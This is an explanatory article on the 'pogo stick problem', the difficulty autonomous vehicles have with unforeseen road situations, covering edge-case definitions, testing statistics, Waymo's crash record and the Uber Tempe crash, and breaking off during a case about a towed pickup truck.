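# The Pogo Stick Problem: Unforeseen Situations and the Failure of Autonomous Vehicles and Robots

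## What the pogo stick problem is

The pogo stick problem is the difficulty that self-driving vehicles, and robots that work among the public, have with situations their developers did not foresee. The name comes from Russell Brandom's July 2018 article in the technology site The Verge. Brandom reported a growing worry among AI experts that reliable self-driving might be years or even decades off, because deep learning (the training of many-layered networks on large numbers of examples) works well only on things similar to its examples. 16gog's *Self-driving cars are headed toward an AI roadblock* (2018) reposted part of the article, including his example of an algorithm that was trained on plenty of housecats and jaguars but still cannot recognise an ocelot.

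Brandom asked Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and former Baidu executive with ties to the self-driving start-up Drive.AI, whether current systems could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick if they had never encountered one before. Ng thought that many teams could handle a pogo stick in a crosswalk, but said that bouncing on one in the middle of a highway would be really dangerous. Rather than "building AI to ...", he wanted developers to work with government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate". The roboticist Rodney Brooks reproduced the exchange in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* and objected that Ng was giving up on cars that fit into the streets as they are.

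Within days, the blog post *Why Won't You Stop Ramming My Car Into Your Body* (Eschaton, 2018) pointed out that Ng's answer had slipped from a crosswalk to a highway, where a pogo stick would be illegal. Brandom had asked about novelty, but Ng's proposal was about lawfulness. Someone can legally bounce through a crosswalk and still be a sight that no driving system has encountered. Better-behaved pedestrians would make some odd scenes rarer, but not those that are already legal.

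"Pogo stick problem" is an informal name, not an established technical term. Most of the relevant research uses the terms "edge cases", "corner cases" or "unknown scenarios".

### Edge cases, foreseen and unforeseen

An edge case is a rare situation at or beyond the limits of what developers designed and tested a system for. Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball, which reflects moving spots of light into the car's cameras.

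Nobody has produced a much more precise definition than that. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found no agreed definition and no numerical threshold for "rare", since rarity depends on the system and where it drives. It adopted a practical test instead: the situation is new or rare, it needs specific design attention, and a full-sized fleet would meet it often enough for it to be a problem. Newness matters as well as rarity, since e-scooters were an edge case when they first appeared on the streets but soon became common. Some researchers reserve "corner case" for ordinary conditions in an awkward combination, such as moderate rain on a bend in dense traffic when somebody brakes hard, but the literature uses the two terms more or less interchangeably.

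The differences between combinations can be subtle. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman compares a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. Both scenes consist of a person, a pole and a sign. A car should stop at the fixed sign, let the person cross and drive on, but it should wait at the worker's sign until the worker turns it to "slow".

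Koopman prefers a wider definition, in which an edge case is anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. By this definition, an undamaged vehicle has met an edge case whenever it makes a mistake. This is a good answer to companies that dismiss an incident as "rare", but it is less useful for predicting the next mistake, because people often discover a gap in the data only after it causes one.

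An unforeseen case, or unknown unknown, is a situation that the developers had not listed before the system encountered it. In the summer of 2024 the robotaxi company Waymo began parking its cars in a lot beside a San Francisco condominium building. The Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) reports that for two weeks the neighbours woke at night to empty cars honking at one another. Waymo had recently added a feature that sounded the horn when another car reversed too close. The feature worked well in the city, but the company "didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often in our own parking lots", according to its statement in CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*. Waymo then changed the software. The developers were familiar with reversing cars, horns and lots full of identical cars, but had not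 considered them together.

A known but unhandled case is one that developers could name in advance but that the system still handles badly. Such cases are easy to list, but a company can leave them unsolved for years. School buses are the usual example. They are common and American drivers learn to stop for them, yet Waymo's cars have repeatedly had trouble around them, so Tech Brew does not count them as an edge case. Koopman cites a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for its buses. Long before that, *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* listed troubles that Brooks expected in his own neighbourhood: a police officer's hand signals, a delivery van that blocks a one-way street, and roadworks that leave a driver no legal way out.

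Whether developers foresaw a situation is therefore separate from whether the system can handle it. A system may cope perfectly well with something its developers never thought of, as Ng claimed about the pogo stick in the crosswalk. Olson similarly says that general-purpose vision software does "a pretty good job" with things like the disco ball.

The pogo stick problem is about situations that nobody has named yet. The pogo stick itself stopped being one when Brandom named it, because any team could then film a colleague on a pogo stick and add the footage to its tests. That would solve very little of the problem, since the next surprise would be something else. Olson compares the hope of listing every situation to a game of Pokémon, in which the player tries to collect the whole set. He thinks it fails because of the long tail, a very large number of kinds of situation that are each rare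 but together common.

### How an automated driving system works

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all the driving, with no person on board expected to take over. The United Nations adopted a global regulation for such systems in 2026, and UN News (2026) lists steering, accelerating, slowing down and signalling among their tasks. The driving task also includes avoiding crashes, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind most of this vocabulary. It doesn't include choosing the destination or the route, as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains. In an ordinary car, even one with a good deal of driver assistance, a human driver deals with situations the engineers didn't anticipate, but a robotaxi has no driver on board to do this.

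The work falls into five steps:

1. Sensing. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect data about the surroundings, and many systems add a detailed map.
2. Recognising. Software picks out objects in the data, labels them as cars, cyclists, pedestrians and so on, and enters them in an internal model of the scene.
3. Predicting. The system estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds.
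4. Planning. It chooses a path and a speed that fit those estimates and the traffic rules.
5. Controlling. It turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration.

Suppose a vehicle that follows these steps encounters a person on a pogo stick. The lidar returns a shape about the size of a person, and "pedestrian" would be a good label for it. Predicting the person's movement looks harder, because a model built from people walking will extrapolate a walk, while this person hops and may land anywhere. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that prediction models in general are biased towards normal behaviour, because developers have little data on people who behave abnormally or break the rules. Olson also finds that odd human behaviour is trickier to handle than odd appearance.

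Many developers are now moving to end-to-end learning, in which one trained model handles most of the steps from sensor data to driving decisions. The vehicle still has to do all five jobs, but engineers no longer write the rules that connect them. Both approaches depend on training data. An out-of-distribution input is sensor data unlike anything in the training set, such as data recorded in rain for a system that has only driven in sunshine.

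Developers also define a system's operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. A domain might be the streets of one city at up to a certain speed, by day or night, but not in snow. Marko and colleagues argue that even a careful description of the domain cannot eliminate unforeseen cases. To write the description, engineers must divide the world into what is relevant to the vehicle and what is not, because otherwise the specification would never end. But since anything physically possible can happen on a road, every such division is wrong somewhere. Even inside the domain, there are far too many combinations of conditions to test. The paper's examples of things that designers might overlook on a highway include cyclists and pedestrians, because the law bars them from it. Ng's example of a pogo stick on a highway is the same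 kind of case, but here it is a reason for engineers to worry.

When a vehicle fails in such a scene, the cause is usually a functional insufficiency, meaning that the vehicle can't do the task safely even though no component is faulty. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the international standard on the subject, covers gaps in both specification and performance. An earlier version, from 2019, left ordinary faults to a separate standard. The problem with Waymo's horns looks like a gap in the specification, because the feature worked as its designers had asked, but they had not asked for an exception in parking lots. A system that Koopman's team once examined had a gap in performance. Its developers certainly meant it to detect people, but it had trouble detecting those in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or construction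 zones and so had included few people in yellow coats and vests.

### Closed and public settings

Machines have worked without drivers or operators for decades in places that keep surprises out. Marko and colleagues note that prediction is comparatively simple in a factory, because the owner controls the space and the people in it have special training. Walls have a similar effect for driverless trains. On the airport trains Brooks describes, glass walls and sliding doors separate the platform from the track, which crosses no other path. Where there is no glass, a person usually keeps watch, as Brooks says happens at the one station without glass walls on Tokyo's driverless Yurikamome line.

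Streets have no walls to keep people out, so anyone can walk into one, including small children, drunks and people with disco balls, and none of them has been trained in how a robotaxi behaves. Local customs add to the variety. Koopman's list includes parking chairs (which residents put out to hold a space), foot races, Halloween and the "Pittsburgh Left", a habit of turning left ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green. Sidewalk delivery robots and robots in public buildings encounter the same untrained public. Gary Marcus writes in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* that more complicated domains tend to have more unanticipated outliers.

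The environment also keeps changing. Marko and colleagues mention new kinds of vehicle and face masks, which became normal on pedestrians within months in 2020. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) records numerous incidents in which robotaxis drove into closed roads and emergency scenes, places that had been ordinary streets shortly before.

Automated vehicles cause some of the change themselves. Marko and colleagues expected in 2020 that putting them on the road would change the behaviour of everything around them. The honking parking lot was one case, since only a fleet of such cars could have produced it. Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* describes another, on a dead-end street in San Francisco. Two Waymo cars touched and stopped moving. A third drove up and waited for the way to clear, which didn't happen until a Waymo employee arrived. Waiting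 is sensible when a human driver will soon move the obstruction, but less so when the obstruction is two automated cars that have also stopped. Data collected before the fleet arrived would not have included this situation, even if it covered every street in the city.

### Three families of response

The most direct response is to improve the machine. Developers collect more driving data, simulate scenes they have never recorded and train models that they hope can reason about a new scene instead of matching it to an old one. They also repair the fleet after failures, sometimes through a software recall, in which the company formally reports a safety defect and fixes it with a software update or an operating restriction. Relying on data alone is inefficient, because less than 1% of what a fleet records is useful, according to the robotaxi company Motional, as reported by Tech Brew. Russell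 Ong of the data-labelling company iMerit told Tech Brew that carmakers would have been comfortable with 99.9% but have learned that the bar is closer to 99.997%. He didn't say what the percentages measure, but at face value the higher bar allows about one thirty-third as many failures.

Another response is to assume that the machine will stay imperfect and to limit or supervise it. An operator can keep the service to a small area, as *Driverless Cars Stall* describes for the early robotaxis in Phoenix. When the vehicle cannot continue safely, it can try to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop. Or it can call for remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives advice or permission while the vehicle still drives itself. Koopman thinks that robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without such help. However, a vehicle must detect that it cannot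 handle a situation before it can stop or call for help.

The remaining family of approaches changes the people, streets and rules around the machine. Ng's appeal to the public is one example. *Driverless Cars Stall* describes another, in Chinese cities that fitted their roads with sensors to send vehicles lane changes and speed limits, which moves part of the sensing from the car to the street. Governments can also make rules for manufacturers. Under the new UN regulation, an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must demonstrate a sound design through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Road trials can expose situations that nobody thought to stage on a track, provided the vehicles drive far enough to encounter them.

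## What miles driven can show about rare situations

How many test miles are enough depends on how many kinds of surprise there are, which nobody knows. Liu and Feng (2022), in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, point out that the long tail remains a challenge after millions of test miles, and that nobody has rigorously defined it or analysed its properties. Some fairly simple arithmetic is still very useful.

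### The heavy-tail argument

Koopman uses the name "drive/fail/fix" for the obvious way to develop a driving system, which is to drive until something goes wrong, repair the software and drive on. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argued that this method might never reach acceptable safety, because surprises may follow a heavy-tailed distribution (roughly, a long tail). Each repair removes one kind of surprise, which helps a lot if that kind was common but very little if it would not have come back for a billion miles.

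Suppose a fleet meets a surprise once every 100,000 miles on average, and engineers permanently fix each kind of surprise the first time a car meets it. If there are 100 kinds, all equally common, each one turns up about once in 10 million miles. The chance that a given kind has not turned up after $m$ miles is $e^{-m/10{,}000{,}000}$, which is 37% after 10 million miles and almost zero after 100 million. If there are 100,000 kinds instead, the fleet still meets a surprise every 100,000 miles, but each kind turns up only about once in 10 billion miles.

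| Miles driven | Still unseen, of 100 kinds | Still unseen, of 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 37% | 99.9% |
| 100 million | 0.005% | 99% |
| 1 billion | practically none | 90% |

Because the kinds are equally common, these percentages are also the share of the original surprise rate that remains. With 100 kinds, engineers make about 63 repairs in the first 10 million miles, which removes 63% of the surprises. With 100,000 kinds, they make nearly 1,000 repairs in 100 million miles, which removes only 1%. Halving the surprise rate takes 7 million miles with 100 kinds and 7 billion with 100,000.

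Real surprises are presumably a mixture of common and rare kinds. If half of them come from 100 common kinds and half from 100,000 rare ones, the rate of surprises falls by half over the first 100 million miles, but only from 50% to 48% of its original level over the next 900 million. An engineer who extrapolated from the early improvement would greatly overestimate the later improvement. This slowdown is roughly what Koopman means by a ceiling.

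Koopman compares the problem with studying a million Powerball lottery tickets to learn what the lottery pays. The sample probably won't include a $1 million prize, let alone the grand prize. He asks developers to catch only enough rare cases that people can live with the rest. He thinks the industry is easily a decade away from this, if anyone can do it at all. The arithmetic shows what a very heavy tail would do to a repair programme, but not how heavy the tail on real roads is.

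### Estimating how many surprises are still new

Developers can get some idea from their own logs of how many kinds of surprise they have yet to see. There are probably many if almost every logged surprise is a one-off, and few if the same kinds keep recurring. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate based on this principle in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of surprises logged.

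This works because each surprise in the log can be compared with all the others. If no other surprise is of the same kind, it would have been new to a log containing only the others. This is true of exactly the surprises whose kind occurs once, so their share of the log estimates how often a surprise is new. If 120 of the 200 surprises in a fleet's log are of kinds that occur once, the estimate is 60%. If that fleet met a surprise every 100,000 miles, it would meet a new kind about every 167,000 miles.

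The estimate also distinguishes the two imaginary fleets. After 100 million miles, each has met about 1,000 surprises. In the fleet that faces 100 kinds of surprise, each kind has appeared about ten times, so there are hardly any singletons and the estimate is close to zero. In the fleet that faces 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are singletons, so the estimate is about 99%.

The formula works only if engineers keep logging a kind of surprise after they have fixed it. If the entries for each kind stop once it is fixed, every kind will appear in the log exactly once, and the formula will always give 100%.

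The result also depends on what the analyst counts as one kind of situation. An analyst could log Koopman's two stop signs, one on a fixed pole and one in a construction worker's hand, as two kinds or as one, "person beside stop sign". Broad categories produce fewer singletons and therefore a more reassuring estimate. The estimate also omits surprises that nobody noticed and does not distinguish a harmless disco ball from something that could kill a person.

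### What has to stay the same

All these calculations assume that the same system will drive future miles in the same mix of conditions as past miles. The heavy-tail example also assumes that each repair works and breaks nothing else. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, Lorenzo Strigini calls the central assumption "invariance in a system and the way it is used", including the environment and the pattern of driving.

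Miles driven in one city don't show how common a situation is in another. The Pittsburgh Left might appear once or not at all in a log from Phoenix, but it is common in Pittsburgh. Snow is a more extreme case. Waymo says the cities in its crash comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so the miles its cars drive there provide no evidence about driving in snow, however many they are.

Software updates are harder to judge, because no general rule determines how much of the old mileage still counts after one. Koopman (2025) wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that each update, which may come weekly, "potentially invalidates previous experience", and that changes in the surroundings can do the same. How much is invalidated depends on the update. One that changes how a car uses its horn in parking lots probably invalidates very little of the earlier record, while a retrained driving model could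 behave differently almost anywhere.

The calculations can still be useful. A further message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* accepts that the assumptions are normally wrong, but argues that it's worth checking whether a claim would hold under the best possible conditions. A company that has too few miles even when every mile counts would also have too few if some didn't count.

### When nothing has happened yet

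The worst events are so rare that a fleet may not have recorded any. A clean record still puts an upper limit on their rate. If a fleet averages $r$ events per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is about $e^{-rn}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance is only 5%, so $e^{-rn} = 0.05$ and $rn = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. The bound is therefore about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a million miles without an event, a fleet's true rate could still be as high as three per million miles.

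In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND research institute, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet was no worse, a developer would need to drive it $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$ miles, or 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, the Google fleet that later became Waymo had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode in six years.

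The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a developer would have to observe 96 deaths to measure a death rate of that size to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars. They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving alone before selling them. Simulation is another way to gather evidence of safety.

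Part of what looked impossible in 2016 has happened, but with paying passengers on board instead of test drivers. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's figure. That doesn't mean it has passed RAND's test. The company reports deaths and serious injuries as a single category because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. In the Center for Auto Safety podcast episode *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman said nobody would know the outcome for about a billion miles. His host objected that constant software changes push the figure higher. At the 2013 human rate, a billion miles would result in about eleven deaths, so a fleet with five or fewer would stand out.

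*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. By the rule of three, which does apply here, the true rate could still be as high as 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles, so Waymo's record is compatible with a rate almost three times theirs. A fleet with the human drivers' rate would have had a one-in-three chance of recording no fatal crashes over the same distance.

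### Why a growing fleet meets more rare events

A growing fleet will have more events even if it drives no worse, because the number of events is the rate multiplied by the miles. Waymo's cars covered about half a million driverless miles in 2022 and 40 million in 2024. An event that happens once in 10 million miles had about a 5% chance of happening in 2022, but would be expected four times in 2024. By the time of its update at 170 million miles, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the same event would happen about every two and a half weeks.

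Mileage figures go out of date quickly. Waymo (2026) reported a little over 220 million miles through March 2026, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million in the following three months, about as far as it drove in the whole period that Teoh and colleagues studied.

A run of strange incidents in the news is weak evidence that the cars are getting worse. If a company halves its failure rate while quadrupling its mileage, the number of failures still doubles. But it would be wrong to dismiss the incidents as an effect of scale, because they still affect real people, and because companies that expand usually enter new cities as well as driving more miles in the old ones. Koopman expects problems with edge cases to increase as long as companies keep expanding.

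A simple rate also fails to describe events that affect many cars at once. In a power cut, hundreds of robotaxis may need help in the same hour, so their miles are not independent trials. A year without a power cut provides little evidence of what will happen during one.

### The crash record so far

Crashes of ordinary severity are common enough to count, so the evidence on them is much stronger. Teoh and colleagues used reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact, so a direct comparison with police records would have been biased against autonomous vehicles. The researchers removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, incidents involving cars under manual control, and incidents that weren't really crashes, then read the remaining 736 accounts.

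The researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymos. Waymo's rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways for both. The researchers admit that the method is subjective, but they counted every "maybe" against the automated cars.

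The study is much less informative about particular places and kinds of crash. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where the estimate is based on only two crashes. For crashes with cyclists, Waymo's estimated rate was 19% above the human rate, but there were only three such crashes, so the 95% interval ran from 62% below to 269% above. Cyclists are a common sight on the road, and if 50 million miles are too few to show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers around cyclists, they can show very little about rarer situations.

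Waymo's own comparison covers more than five times the distance and adds Atlanta. It starts from the same kind of federal report but counts crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, regardless of who was at fault.

| Comparison | Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60–75%) |
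| Teoh and colleagues | With an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68–89%) |
| Waymo | With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower (79–85%) |
| Waymo | With an airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower (77–85%) |
| Waymo | With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower (85–99%) |

The intervals in Waymo's rows come from a standard Poisson calculation on the crash counts that its percentages imply, with the human rate treated as exact. Those percentages imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small count, but the difference is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. Waymo relies on police reports to confirm these cases and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so the count could rise a little.

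The two injury results are close, at 81% and 82%, but they are based on very different crash rates. Waymo's human benchmark is two and a half times as high as the one in the IIHS study. In San Francisco it is five times as high, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles against 1.27. This is partly because Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used an urban area that includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo also raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. When counting its own cars' crashes, Waymo includes alleged injuries that the IIHS researchers would have dismissed as too slight to report.

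Koopman has complained that the human baseline is difficult to determine, and these figures support his point. But even comparing the higher of Waymo's crash rates for its own cars with the lower human rate from the IIHS study, Waymo's rate is still about 55% lower. The years and cities don't match exactly, but the mismatch would have to be very large to reverse the result.

A subtler problem is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Nearly half of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody on board. Waymo replies that its airbag figures show a similar reduction, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seat. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars.

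Neither comparison covers other companies. Most publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can count their crashes but can't calculate a rate per mile.

### What happened in the serious crashes

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews Waymo's reports to NHTSA on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle ran into a Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 12, someone hit a stationary Waymo from a different direction, and in 12 more someone ran into a moving one. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo. In the last four, the blame was mixed or unclear.

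This fits Waymo's own comparison, in which injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the human benchmark but front-to-rear crashes are only 48% below it. A careful driver can avoid hitting others more easily than it can stop them from hitting it. Waymo wrote the accounts that the reporter read, so some caution about blame is warranted. In one rear-end crash, for example, the car had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have been there.

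In nearly all the mistakes the review found, the car stopped where it shouldn't have or stayed there too long. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it. After more than two minutes, a fifth, an SUV, swung out and collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain.

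Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, as well as crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. So this crash, the most alarming of the 78 and the closest to an unforeseen case, presumably isn't counted in the 82%. One crash would hardly change that number, but excluding crashes without contact means the comparison misses the harm that a badly placed stationary car does to the traffic around it.

### Whether a low crash rate makes rare failures tolerable

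Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge autonomous vehicles by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, he complained that people expect these vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo estimates that at 4 million miles a week it prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that estimate is right, taking the cars off the road because of their odd failures would lead to more serious injuries.

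The heavy-tail argument concerns how quickly repairs can reduce the rate of surprises, so it does not answer this point. The rate can be low even if every surprise is new. Injury figures already include injuries from unforeseen situations. As long as the cities and the software stay much the same, a fleet with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles will probably continue to have about that rate, including crashes in situations it has never met before. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey keeps his claim within these limits, calling the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

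The averages are a worse guide to failures that don't end in a crash. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the company's data incomplete. If a stationary robotaxi held up an ambulance, for example, a patient could die from the delay, and a count of crashes would miss it. Understanding AI mentions a passenger whose Waymo reached the edge of its permitted area in Miami and stopped across a highway on-ramp. Other cars swerved around it for 45 minutes, and because none hit it, the incident doesn't count as a crash. Koopman says of near misses that "getting lucky doesn't scale". The US 101 case began in much the same way and ended with a truck falling off the road.

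These cases show that the crash figures omit some harm, but not how much. Human drivers stop in bad places too, and without per-mile counts for both human drivers and autonomous vehicles, nobody can say which do it more. Low recorded harm doesn't mean the unrecorded harm is also low, but a few incidents don't cancel hundreds of avoided injuries either.

The risk of a single very bad event is the hardest to weigh. If a fleet had a hidden flaw that killed 20 people once every billion miles on average, say by stopping a car in the path of a train, that flaw alone would cause 2 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Yet the fleet would have about a 76% chance of driving 271 million miles without the flaw causing a crash, and its record until then could be excellent. There is no evidence that any fleet has such a flaw, but the mileage so far can't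 rule one out, so engineers have to look for it by other means.

Even much smaller disasters have mattered more in practice than average crash rates. Teoh and colleagues recall that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and close two programmes: Uber's, after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's, after a car dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. They also say that a crash rate below the human average doesn't make a service "safe". That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be a higher standard.

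Critics also object to the averages on moral grounds. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* reproduces the argument that a drug company can't excuse a death in a trial of a cancer drug by saying that people die of cancer anyway. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because regulators approve drugs that harm some patients if they help many more. But regulators also investigate the individual deaths and don't accept a good average as an explanation.

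Koopman similarly treats a reduction in total harm as the starting point in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*. He and the legal scholar William Widen also want a vehicle to be safer than a human driver in comparable conditions, to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and to avoid driving negligently. Ordinary drivers will recognise the last condition, since someone who passes a stopped school bus gets a ticket even after thirty years of clean driving.

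## How an unfamiliar scene defeats driving software

Investigators and companies have documented a few failures of driving software in enough detail for outsiders to trace them from the sensors to the brakes. In the four cases below, no component was faulty and the sensors picked up what mattered. The software failed afterwards, when it had to recognise an object, predict a movement, plan a response or remember an instruction. Three of the cases involve Waymo, but this doesn't show that its software is worse than that of its American competitors, because Waymo has to report its defects and drives far more driverless miles than they do.

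### Recognition: the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing an automated driving system in a Volvo SUV in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with a safety driver behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. It hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

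The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The system tracked her from then on but kept changing her label.

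| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (an unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
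| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. It needed at least two positions to calculate an object's speed and direction from lidar, so after each change it had only one position for Herzberg and treated her as a new, stationary object.

When a label lasted long enough for a comparison, the software still made wrong predictions because of another rule, which gave most objects a goal based on their label. The usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane, so the software predicted that Herzberg, who was walking across the road, would travel up the lane beside the car. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal. The software could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it labelled them pedestrians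 and kept the label, and it never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian.

The software still took the woman to be a stationary object 1.5 seconds before impact, and planned to steer to the right of her. At 1.2 seconds it predicted a collision, but by then it was too late to steer around her. Uber had programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second after such a prediction, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and the design didn't allow maximum braking just to soften an impact. The system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown, but the car was still going 39 mph when it hit her.

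The car had enough time to stop. It was about 50 metres from Herzberg when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact. Uber limited the system's braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by only 5 m/s² each second. By a rough calculation, a car doing 44.6 mph would need 42 metres to stop under those limits, including 26 metres while the braking built up.

Something was moving across the road towards the car's lane, which was reason enough for a competent driver to slow down without first deciding whether it was a person or a bicycle. Four nights later, the police placed an officer in dark clothes with a bicycle at the same spot. A driver could see her from 637 feet away, although he or she was moving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

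The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works.

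Uber had done little to guard against this. The previous autumn it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It rarely checked the cabin videos, even though those checks had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

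Uber's setup also turned off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Volvo's system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

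### Prediction: a pickup truck towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards through Phoenix. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in the centre turn lane, where it shouldn't have been, and the pickup stuck out diagonally into the traffic lane to the right. A Waymo with no passengers came up behind in that lane, and its front left corner clipped the pickup.

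The tow truck kept going, and a second empty Waymo hit the same pickup two minutes later, according to the crash reports reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7013* and *Report 30270-6878*. One Waymo was heading south at 35 mph and the other east at 23 mph, so the tow truck had evidently turned a corner between the collisions. Nobody was hurt, because in each collision the vehicles were moving in the same direction at similar speeds.

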